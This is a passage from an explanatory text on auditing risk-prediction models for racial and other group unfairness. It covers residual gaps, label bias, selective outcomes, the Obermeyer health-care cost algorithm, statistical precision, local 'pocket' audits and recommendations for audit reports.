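How much accuracy a developer must give up depends on the tool. In *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025) refitted PATTERN, the federal prison tool that over-predicts general recidivism for Black men and women relative to White people of the same sex. They used logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best fit the outcomes, and added a penalty that grows when Black and White people with the same score have different rates of rearrest.

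A penalty like this can lead the model to lower someone's score for a more serious criminal history simply because that evens out the rates. Hester and colleagues therefore required the score to rise with more serious criminal history and to fall with participation in rehabilitation programs.

Calibration within racial groups improved, and the overall AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. The loss differed by group:

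| Group | AUC before refitting | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| White | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Black | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| Asian | 0.84 | 0 |
| Native American | 0.70 | 0 |

Hispanic people, whom the penalty formula doesn't mention, lost the most accuracy.

Forcing perfect calibration would not reduce every model to predicting the same baseline rate for everyone, contrary to what Hester and colleagues conclude. In the running example, a model that uses both race and priors can predict 0.5 and 0.2 in group A and 0.6 and 0.2 in group B. This model is perfectly calibrated within groups and more accurate than the original. The loss of accuracy comes from seeking calibration without letting the score depend on race, but using race raises legal objections.

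Better calibration also leaves most of PATTERN's prediction gap in place. For general recidivism, a version with no residual gap between Black and White men would still have a prediction gap of 0.068, compared with 0.113 now.

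## What does a gap in residuals establish about unfairness?

In the running example, the model gives everyone with many priors a prediction of 0.6, and 50% of those in group A and 60% of those in group B are arrested again. Suppose a judge wants to detain only people whose risk is above 55%. If the judge relies on the model, everyone with many priors will be detained, including 60 people in A whose average risk is below that line. The judge will unintentionally hold A to a stricter standard than B.

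This is the main reason to read a residual gap as bias. A residual gap on the probability scale also casts doubt on an assumption behind the usual defense of unequal predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a single threshold by assuming that scores match people's real risks. How much doubt the gap casts on that assumption depends on the quality of the records.

### Cleary's rule

Psychologists developed this idea of bias in the 1960s, when the Civil Rights Act of 1964 drew public attention to entrance exams and hiring tests. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for members of a group if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for them. To apply the rule, a researcher fits one regression line that predicts, say, college grades from test scores, and checks whether its predictions are consistently too high or too low for a group. The line's residuals average zero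 over everyone, so if one of two groups has a positive average, the other has a negative one. Fitting a separate line for each group also reveals errors that cancel in the averages.

Cleary compared SAT scores with the grades of Black and White students at three integrated colleges. At the two in the East, the regression lines for the two groups didn't differ significantly. At the one in the Southwest, the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, and Cleary called the test slightly biased in their favor. Researchers often cite the rule from Cleary's 1968 journal article.

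The approach is now standard practice. Three professional associations in education and psychology have jointly published guidance on testing since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The current edition, the *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, treats fairness as a fundamental part of a test's validity. In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Aguinis and Culpepper define predictive bias as a difference between groups in the regression equations that predict performance. They argue that selecting people with a test biased in this way violates equal treatment.

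*Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) recommends Cleary's method and a comparison of AUCs for criminal justice tools. It reports that researchers haven't found widespread predictive bias by race in these tools. But much of the evidence it summarizes concerns predictive accuracy, and equal accuracy doesn't rule out a residual gap. Adding 0.1 to the score of everyone in group A would leave that group's AUC unchanged, because the ranking within the group stays the same, but it would lower the group's average residual by 0.1.

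### Thorndike's two objections

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes how the psychologist Robert Thorndike challenged this view in 1971. One of his objections was that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test, which a regression line can't show. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. The calibrated score from the threshold example meets Cleary's rule but not this one. With a cut at 0.5, it flags 50 people in A, where 45 have the outcome (a ratio of 1.11), and 20 people in B, where 36 have it (0.56). The psychologist Richard Darlington showed that the two rules conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership.

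Thorndike's other, more basic objection is that Cleary's rule assumes the outcome is relevant, reliable and unbiased. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that later, larger studies also found that the SAT over-predicted Black students' grades, and suggest that the SAT may be biased, but less so than the grades. If professors graded Black students too harshly, for example, the students' grades would fall below a correct prediction, and the residuals would make the test look too generous to them.

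### When records differ between groups

Corbett-Davies and Goel use the term "label bias" for errors in the recorded outcome, and consider it "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Label bias affects a comparison of groups when the size of the errors differs between the groups. Mayson points out that most criminal justice tools predict arrest, which is a poor proxy for crime.

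Suppose 40 of every 100 people reoffend in both groups. Police patrol A's neighborhoods more heavily and arrest 30 of the 40 there, but only 20 of the 40 in B. An auditor who has only the arrest records compares two models:

| Model | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Residual gap for arrests | Residual gap for reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.10 | 0 |
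| Predictions that match arrest rates | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |

The model with equal predictions treats two equally risky groups alike, but unequal recording of arrests creates a residual gap, so the model appears to under-predict for A. The model that matches arrest rates scores A as one and a half times as risky as B, yet it passes Cleary's rule because the same unequal recording hides its residual gap.

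The two columns of gaps differ by a fixed amount. Call the true rate minus the recorded rate the unrecorded rate, which is 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B. Then:

residual gap for behavior = residual gap for records + (unrecorded rate in A − unrecorded rate in B)

Nobody knows the unrecorded rates exactly, but an auditor can use the formula to work out how unequal they would have to be to change a conclusion. Using the observed rates for the three COMPAS categories as predictions gave a residual gap of +0.044 between Black and White defendants. That gap would disappear if unrecorded reoffending were 4.4 percentage points more common among White defendants.

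The same kind of unequal policing can't explain the result for PATTERN's general scale. The residual gap between Black and White men was −0.045, which means the scale over-predicted reoffending for Black men. If police miss more reoffending by White men, the true gap is further below zero. The violent scale had a residual gap of +0.050, which unequal recording could explain in principle. But Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that arrests for violence are much less distorted than arrests for drug offenses. The racial makeup of people arrested for violent crimes is in line with victims' reports and with surveys in which people report their own offenses. One study found that White offenders were somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault.

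Label bias is more serious in some settings than in others. A bank that wants to predict missed payments can record them directly, as Corbett-Davies and Goel observe, so its label is the event it cares about.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even a bank with perfect records sees repayments only from applicants it approved. Similarly, nobody observes what defendants who stay in jail would have done if released. If judges act on information that the model lacks, the people they release aren't typical of everyone with the same score.

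This could account for the whole residual gap in the running example. Suppose A originally had 90 people with many priors, and judges released the 60 in the example. Of the 90, 45 had a risk of 0.8 and 45 had a risk of 0.4, so the model's prediction of 0.6 was right on average. Judges recognized 30 of the higher-risk people and detained them. That left 15 people with a risk of 0.8 and 45 with a risk of 0.4. Their expected new arrests are 12 and 18, which add up to the 30 in the example. If judges released everyone in B, the auditor finds a residual gap of −0.06 even though the model was right about both groups.

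Selection can also hide an error. If people in B with many priors had a true risk of 0.7, and judges detained enough of the riskiest to bring the rate among those released down to 0.6, the model would appear to be right about B.

A related problem arises when someone acts on the score and prevents the outcome. Neher and Wolfson describe patients who get an effective treatment because a model rated their risk as high. Fewer of them have the event than the model predicted, so the model seems to overestimate their risk, although it may have been right about what would have happened without treatment. Treating one group more often than another therefore creates a residual gap.

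One proposal is to replace the observed outcome in the residual with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. Suppose that, in the version of the running example with a treatment program, probation officers chose people for the program because of their scores. The residual for people in A with many priors would then use the 36 new arrests expected without the program instead of the 30 observed. That makes the prediction of 0.6 correct, and the residual gap disappears.

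Neher and Wolfson estimate the missing outcomes by combining a model of what happens to untreated people with a model of who gets treated. The estimate is consistent if either model is correct, but both models can use only recorded characteristics, so the correction can fail if doctors treat people for unrecorded reasons.

### The health-care algorithm

A tool can have a large residual gap for the outcome that matters even when it has almost none for the outcome it predicts. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Because a high score brings help, under-prediction harms patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained the algorithm's scores, inputs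 and label from a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, with an average age of 51. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

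| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the same score, Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than White patients, so an audit of costs would find little bias. But at the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. Diagnoses depend partly on seeing a doctor, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so a count of conditions might be distorted. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol.

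The two results are consistent because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicts these costs accurately must therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

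Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to measure the effect on who qualifies. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A new algorithm is unlikely to reach that figure, because the simulation uses patients' actual illnesses, which a real tool has to predict. A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and examined the top 3% of scores in each.

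| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors, who made the final decisions about enrollment, corrected little of the problem. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, and would have been 18.3% Black if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same score.

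The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it kept the inputs and training method the same but tested a label that combined health with costs. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions isn't necessarily the one correct label. The program exists partly to save money, and the patients who benefit most may be neither the sickest nor the most expensive. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems simply assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

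### Calibrated scores that discriminate

Even with a perfect label, a zero residual gap doesn't show that a model is fair. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's redlining example, a bank uses a calibrated score but treats creditworthy Black applicants unfairly by ignoring everything except zip code. Discrimination can also occur when a model has too little information about the favored group.

Suppose that half the people in each of two groups have a risk of 0.5 and half have a risk of 0.1. The model can tell them apart in A but gives everyone in B the average score of 0.3. If a judge detains people with a score above 0.4:

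| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average prediction | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average residual | 0 | 0 |
| Share detained | 50% | 0% |

The score is calibrated within both groups, and the outcome, prediction and residual gaps are all zero. But the judge detains half of group A and releases equally risky people in group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how someone could do this deliberately by making White defendants' scores less precise, so that none of them reaches the detention threshold.

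Risk categories can hide unequal treatment in a similar way. In the next example, the people in each cell are evenly split between the risks shown.

| Category | Risks in A | Risks in B | Outcome rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 20% |
| High | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 50% |

The developer used a different cutoff for each group, so a person with a risk of 0.3 is rated high in A and low in B. An audit of the categories finds nothing wrong, because people rated high have an average risk of 50% in both groups.

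Developers can also cause such problems by accident. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that developers commonly drop features that predict better in one group than in another. This throws away information that could separate low-risk from high-risk people in the same group, even though it may seem fair.

Darlington had noticed a version of this weakness in 1971. He rewrote Cleary's rule in terms of correlations:

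correlation of score with group = correlation of outcome with group / correlation of score with outcome

If the outcome has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership, a test that correlates 0.8 with the outcome must correlate 0.25 with group membership to pass. A test that correlates 0.4 with the outcome must correlate 0.5 with group membership. So a test that predicts individual outcomes less well needs scores that are more strongly correlated with group membership.

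### Misjudged without intent

A residual gap can be real without coming from a discriminatory design. Noise in an input is enough to make a model over-predict for the group with the lower average outcome. This could explain the SAT's over-prediction of Black students' grades if those grades were lower on average. Leaving out a variable, such as sex, can have the same effect. Either problem can occur without anyone intending it, even if the developer used all the available data.

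The people affected are still misjudged. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, and this two-point difference held across the range of scores. A court that detained everyone with a score of 6 or more would detain a woman who scored 7 and release a man who scored 5, though they posed about the same risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider decisions based only on these scores to be discrimination against women. They follow the economist Gary Becker, whose definition of discrimination covers people who act out of ignorance as well as prejudice.

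That argument is strongest when the developer could fix the error and doesn't. A court can fix the error for women by using a tool that takes sex into account. US courts are suspicious of government decisions based on sex or race, but in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved a tool that used gender, because doing so made it more accurate. The defendant had objected on due process grounds, so the court didn't decide whether the tool violated equal protection. The developer is less clearly to blame when the missing information would be costly to collect, but a judge who knows about the error still has a reason to discount the score.

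How much harm a residual gap does also depends on how people use the scores and what they would do without them. Judges who rely on intuition may make larger errors than the tool. Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on how risk tools affected racial disparities in legal decisions. Ten found that adopting a tool didn't create or worsen disparities, eight found that it reduced them, and three found evidence of harm. Few of the articles used the strongest design, which compares decisions before and after a tool's adoption, so the review is weak evidence that the tools are harmless. But its mixed findings show that an auditor can't infer the effect on decisions from the residuals alone.

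### Evidence that separates the explanations

The file in the running example fits several explanations equally well: a feature that predicts less strongly in A, a missing variable, selective release, a program that prevented arrests, or unequal recording. More records of the same kind wouldn't help an auditor choose among them, but other kinds of evidence could.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that tests it |
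|---|---|
| Police or doctors record the outcome unequally | A second outcome measure with different sources of error |
| Outcomes are missing for people detained or refused | Outcomes for comparable people whom someone released or approved |
| Action on the score prevented the outcome | Outcomes for comparable people who didn't get the treatment |
| The model lacks a feature or measures it badly | The missing feature, or repeated measurements |

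A second outcome measure is most useful if its errors have a different cause from the first's. Convictions are a poor check on arrests, because heavier policing also leads to more convictions. Victims' reports are better, since they don't depend on whom the police choose to stop. In the health-care study, laboratory results served as the second measure.

To learn about people without outcomes, an auditor can use disagreement among decision makers. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the outcomes of people whom only the lenient judges release give some information about those whom the strict judges detain. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that human decisions are often random enough for this kind of estimate. ProPublica more simply followed defendants for two years after they left custody. That approach includes more people, but time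 in jail may have changed their risk.

An auditor can add a feature to test whether missing information explains the residual gap, as program attendance can in the running example. Even if the auditor finds such a feature, the error is still a fault in the original model, which gives people who attended the program a score that is too high. The same test can reveal discrimination when the residual gap is zero. An auditor of the redlining bank who added income and credit history would find that many of the Black applicants it refused were good risks.

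## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Both gaps are estimated from a limited number of people. The estimates would be somewhat different with another sample, or if the same people had by chance had different outcomes. Chance affects the residual gap more than the prediction gap, and small groups more than large ones.

### Why the residual gap is harder to measure

Residuals vary a lot even when the model is right, since a correct risk of 0.6 still leaves a residual of +0.4 or −0.6. In the running example, the scores have a variance of about 0.04 in each group and the residuals about 0.20. The 95% margin of error for a gap is:

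margin = 1.96 × square root of (variance in A / people in A + variance in B / people in B)

| People per group | Margin for the prediction gap | Margin for the residual gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.5 points | ±12.4 points |
| 500 | ±2.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.2 points | ±2.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | ±1.2 points |

An auditor needs five times as many people to measure the residual gap as precisely as the prediction gap, because the variance is five times as large.

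If the 200 people in the running example are a sample from a larger population, the prediction gap of 0.08 has an interval from 0.02 to 0.14, so it is clearly positive. The residual gap of −0.06 has an interval from −0.18 to +0.06, which includes zero. The auditor would need about 870 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a residual gap of that size. If the file instead covers everyone the tool scored, the prediction gap is exact for those people, but part of the residual gap may still come from chance differences in who had a new arrest.

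The Broward County file is large enough for its main results. The published counts give a margin of error of about 0.03 for the COMPAS residual gap between Black and White defendants, both for yes-or-no calls (−0.113) and for rates in three categories (+0.044), so neither sign is likely to be due to chance. The PATTERN review included only 96 Asian women, so a comparison between them and White women would have a margin of error of at least 9 percentage points, however many White women the auditor included.

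Many studies that test a model on new data are too small to give reliable answers, as Riley notes in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. Riley recommends calculating the sample size each model needs instead of using a rule of thumb. For a margin of 2 points on the residual gap, the formula above gives about 3,800 people per group.

### Bootstrap intervals

Many audit results, such as Shapley shares, have no simple formula for the margin. Auditors usually estimate it with a bootstrap, which works like this for two groups of 500:

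1. Draw 500 people at random from group A, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Do the same for group B.
2. Recalculate the result with these people.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The random reweighting of COMPAS defendants described earlier is a variant of this. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which tests fairness corrections for a vendor's early-warning system, uses 5,000 resamples for each measure and keeps the fitted corrections fixed. Its intervals therefore reflect who happened to be in the test data, but not how the corrections would change if they were refitted.

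If a file has several records per person, or many patients from each hospital, the auditor should resample people or hospitals rather than individual records. Records from the same source tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent usually makes the intervals too narrow.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the bootstrap is unreliable for extremely small samples. If 12 people all have a predicted risk of 0.1 and none of them has the outcome, every residual is −0.1, so every resample averages −0.1 and the interval has zero width. The interval seems to prove over-prediction, even though correct predictions would produce this result 28% of the time.

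### Testing many groups

An auditor who tests 20 unrelated groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model has no errors. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 tests, this raises the multiplier in the margin formula from 1.96 to 3.02, and the margin for a residual gap between two groups of 500 from 5.5 to 8.5 points.

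The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as "women" and "women under 25" do. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to find margins that account for this overlap and hold for all groups at once. They scale the margins to group size, because a single margin would have to be wide enough for the smallest group.

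They also allow a looser standard for flagging a group than for declaring it safe, because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false assurance. When they examined 58 groups of COMPAS defendants, defined by race, sex and age, they flagged those whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. Their method is designed to keep the expected share of false flags at or below 10%, so some flags may still be false.

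*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summary measures of how much performance varies across groups are too high on average, because they count sampling noise as disparity. Suppose a model's true average residual is zero in each of ten groups, and the residual variance is 0.20. In a typical sample of 100 people per group, the highest and lowest average residuals would still differ by about 14 percentage points.

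### Concentration and differences among similar people

Even a precise average can hide errors that cancel out, as in groups C and D. A residual gap can arise in two ways. One group may have a larger share of the kinds of people for whom the model is wrong regardless of group, or the model may make different errors for similar people from different groups.

An auditor who sorts people into sets, for example by prior arrests, can separate the two:

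concentration part = sum over sets of (share of A in the set − share of B in the set) × (A's average residual + B's average residual) / 2

within-set part = sum over sets of (share of A in the set + share of B in the set) / 2 × (A's average residual − B's average residual)

In the running example, the model is wrong only about people with many priors, who make up 60% of A and 40% of B. Their average residual is −0.10 in A and zero in B. The concentration part is 0.20 × −0.05 = −0.01, and the within-set part is 0.50 × −0.10 = −0.05, so most of the −0.06 gap comes from errors that differ between the groups for people with similar records. If people with many priors had a residual of −0.10 in both groups, the gap would be −0.02, all of it from concentration, and a developer could remove it by correcting the prediction for everyone with many priors.

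Other performance measures can differ between groups without any such error, as error rates do under infra-marginality. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that this can happen even when each group's predictions are the best possible.

### A local audit, step by step

The difficulty is choosing the sets. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, learn them from the data. They call the sets "pockets" and proceed as follows:

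1. They split the data at random into a development sample (40%), a discovery sample (30%) and an audit sample (30%). If patients come from many hospitals, each hospital goes entirely into one sample.
2. On the discovery sample, they train a random forest to predict the outcome. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts records into small end groups by asking about their features. Two records count as similar if many trees put them in the same end group. Features that don't predict the outcome therefore have little influence on similarity.
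3. They link each record to the records most similar to it and divide the resulting network into pockets.
4. They make a second set of pockets with a simpler linear method, which is better at catching errors that follow one strong predictor.
5. They freeze both sets and assign the audit records to them. A record that fits no pocket well stays out.
6. They calculate the average error in each pocket and the difference in that error between groups.

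The method forms pockets without using race or the model's errors, so the same pockets can be used to compare several models. It also keeps the discovery and audit samples separate, so it never tests a pocket on the outcomes used to find it.

A pocket qualifies for testing only if it has at least 100 audit records and the predictions imply at least ten people with the outcome and ten without. For a comparison between groups, each group in the pocket must meet these requirements. With hospital data, the records must also come from at least 15 hospitals, and no hospital may supply more than 20% of them. Modenesi and colleagues list as untested any pocket that doesn't qualify.

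For the rest, they simulate thousands of data sets in which no pocket has an error, and record the largest apparent error in any pocket of each one, measured in standard errors. They use the level that this maximum rarely exceeds to set the margins for all pockets, so the chance of any false flag should stay near 5%. They also set a minimum standard error for yes-or-no outcomes, which prevents the false certainty in the example of the 12 people.

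A wide interval that includes zero doesn't show that a pocket is free of error. Modenesi and colleagues therefore also report which error sizes each interval rules out.

### What it found in care management

Modenesi and colleagues define error as prediction minus outcome. The figures below reverse their signs, so a positive number again means under-prediction.

They applied the audit to 48,784 synthetic patient-years that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the records in their study of a care-management algorithm. The algorithm predicts costs, so they first converted its scores into expected numbers of chronic conditions. Overall, the converted score predicted 1.35 conditions per patient-year, close to the 1.36 in the data.

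But the score was wrong in all five pockets from the random forest. In a pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which held a third of the data, it under-predicted by 0.78 conditions. In the four healthier pockets it over-predicted by 0.19 to 0.72. The error was much larger in one of the linear pockets, the 3% of patient-years with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, where the score predicted 4.3 conditions, against 7.7 in the data.

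The score under-predicted the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients (interval 0.47 to 0.82). Part of this gap arose because the score under-predicted for both groups in the high-blood-pressure pocket, which held 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones. That 16-point difference accounts for very roughly 0.16 to 0.24 of the 0.65, if each healthier pocket held a smaller share of Black patients than of White ones. The rest is a difference between similar Black and White patients. Modenesi and colleagues detected such a difference in three of the five pockets, and it was 0.61 conditions in the high-blood-pressure pocket.

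Training a new model to predict illness instead of cost removed most of both problems. No pocket showed a detectable error or a Black-White gap, although an overall gap of 0.13 remained. The same analysis also showed that a model trained on costs over-predicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

These numbers come from synthetic data, which don't preserve the links between records of the same patient. They show which parts of a disparity a local audit can separate, but they don't measure the gap among real patients.

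### Deaths in intensive care

The second application was to APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. Hospitals use it to compare their death rates with a benchmark. The audit covered 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals.

| Stays | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Average residual, in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.0% | 8.1% | −2.9 | −4.8 to −0.9 |
| Low-risk pocket | 5.4% | 2.4% | −3.0 | −4.2 to −1.9 |
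| Mostly ventilated patients | 21.2% | 16.9% | −4.3 | −8.5 to −0.03 |
| Moderate-risk pocket | 5.7% | 5.4% | −0.2 | −2.2 to +1.7 |

In the low-risk pocket, which held half of the stays, the score predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred. A hospital with many such patients would look better against the benchmark than it should. The result for ventilated patients is much less certain and would not be significant at a stricter level. Modenesi and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory because they added it after using the audit sample for another purpose.

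They found no difference in errors between Black and White patients, but the data allowed that comparison in only two pockets. They couldn't compare Hispanic and White patients, because most of the Hispanic patients came from a few hospitals. They didn't test a fourth pocket, of neurological cases, because more than a fifth of those cases came from one hospital.

### Where the local audit did worse

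Modenesi and colleagues ran simulations with a planted error and scored each method on how well it located the affected people. When only one demographic group had the error, the combined audit scored higher than the best alternative grouping in 15 of 17 scenarios. When the error affected everyone in some region of the data, the combined audit scored higher in 12 of 15 scenarios with the smaller error, but in only 8 of 15 with the larger one.

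The audit lost most clearly to a grouping that learns directly from the model's errors. When the error followed a feature unrelated to the outcome, the audit scored 0.43 against 0.75 with yes-or-no outcomes, and 0.07 against 0.17 with continuous ones. This happens because the audit defines similarity by the outcome, which scatters people with the error across pockets. It also scored 0.28 against 0.69 when risk was high at both ends of a feature's range and the model was wrong at only one end.

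When records came from 150 clusters of related cases, the audit also falsely flagged at least one pocket for average error in 9.1% of simulations without any error, instead of the intended 5%.

Smaller pockets locate errors better but make each estimate less precise. In hospital readmission data for people with diabetes, the random forest produced 37 pockets, and 20 had enough data to compare Black and White patients. None showed a gap, but only 9% of Black patients' hospital stays were in pockets where the interval ruled out a gap of more than 5 points.

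### Searching for groups with different residuals

Neher and Wolfson search for the errors directly with an "unfairness tree". For each feature, such as age, they sort patients from lowest to highest and track the cumulative shares of outcomes and predicted risk. If the model is equally good at every age, the two shares rise together. The test statistic is the largest difference between them.

The researchers shuffle the pairs of outcomes and predictions among the patients 500 times to find out how large a difference chance could produce. If any feature passes a Bonferroni-corrected test, the tree splits the patients at the feature value with the largest difference, and the search starts again in each of the two groups.

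The test compares shares, so it can't detect an error that is proportionally the same for everyone. A model that underestimated every patient's risk by 10% would pass.

With 1,000 simulated patients, the tree made a false split in 4.8% of the runs that contained no error. It detected large errors in 94% of runs, moderate ones in 36% and small ones in 11%. Even when the errors were large, it identified the combination of two features behind them only 29% of the time.

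Neher and Wolfson then tested six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data on 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s. All six performed similarly overall. For one of them, the tree showed that the model under-predicted risk in a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had slow relief of chest pain and no earlier cardiovascular disease, and over-predicted it in a group of 5,993 US patients without certain warning signs.

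The errors the tree finds are probably smaller than they appear, because it picks the splits where errors look largest. Neher and Wolfson treat these findings as exploratory and checked them on patients they had set aside. Many of the patterns reappeared, most reliably in groups of at least 50 patients.

### Audits that fail without warning

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built synthetic data with known unfairness for 16 diseases, then broke the assumptions of their own audit. They measured differences in error rates instead of residuals, but the failures they found apply to both.

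One problem was that the audit had too little data. It never found a significant difference by age, but the average difference was 11 points and the smallest it could reliably detect was 33. The result therefore didn't show that the model treated ages alike. For 12 of the 15 characteristics tested, the observed difference was smaller than the audit could reliably detect. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) found that another audit method also depended on group size. That method confirmed a planted gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and 95% when it had 120.

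The part of the audit that diagnoses causes failed more seriously. It measures how much the predictions change when the auditor replaces features that may act as proxies, and how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes in the affected group. It compares both with the same measurements on data that have no planted unfairness, then returns one of three labels: a problem in the model, a problem in the records, or no material disparity.

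| Situation | Runs | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| At most one cause, right proxies | 144 | All correct |
| Both causes present | 48 | Model in 21, records in 27 |
| Cause in the model, wrong proxies | 48 | Model in 0, records in 12, no disparity in 36 |

The rule could return only one cause, so when both were present, it missed at least one. Anyone who acted on its diagnosis would fix either the model or the records and leave the other problem in place. The same applies to a residual gap that comes partly from a missing feature and partly from unequal policing.

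With the wrong proxies, the audit missed the cause every time, and its output gave no sign that the proxies were wrong. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing and justifying the proxies before the audit, publishing the list with the result, and treating the diagnosis as a ranking of possible explanations. Reporting both measurements instead of one label would also have shown when there were two causes.

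They found a similar problem when monitoring a model over time. At one alarm threshold, their monitor detected 40 of 48 planted changes and raised 27 false alarms, all of them in one of the three simulated populations. A threshold that works well for one population may therefore fail for another.

### What an audit report needs

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, asks researchers to evaluate performance in key subgroups. For an audit of the two gaps, a sound report would follow these steps:

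1. Before looking at the outcomes, write down the groups, the outcome, the scale or threshold of the predictions, the features, and the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Give the number of people and the number of outcomes in every group, and say whom the file leaves out.
3. Give the average prediction, outcome and residual for each group, and all three gaps with their intervals. State whether a residual is outcome minus prediction or the reverse.
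4. Give the smallest gap that the data could reliably detect in each group. List groups that were too small to test as unresolved.
5. State how many groups and measures the audit tested, and how the intervals allow for this.
6. Show the residuals at different scores and among similar people, and separate concentration from differences within those sets.
7. For each attribution, name the method and the features, and give intervals for the shares.
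8. Confirm any group that a search discovered on people whom the search didn't use.
9. Describe known faults in the recorded outcomes, and calculate how unequal the recording would have to be to reverse the result. No confidence interval covers this kind of error.

For groups too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests collecting more data, pooling related groups, or looking at other evidence, such as the features the tool uses and how staff apply it.

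The audit report should also recommend what to do next. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose four options: correct the model, collect more data, keep monitoring, or take no action for now. The choice depends on the size of the gap, the width of its interval, the number of relevant cases in the smaller group, and the costs of acting and waiting. In their simulations, decisions made with this rule cost 19% less on average than decisions based on the size of the gap alone. With 100 people per group, the residual gap of −0.06 in the running example would be a reason to collect more data.
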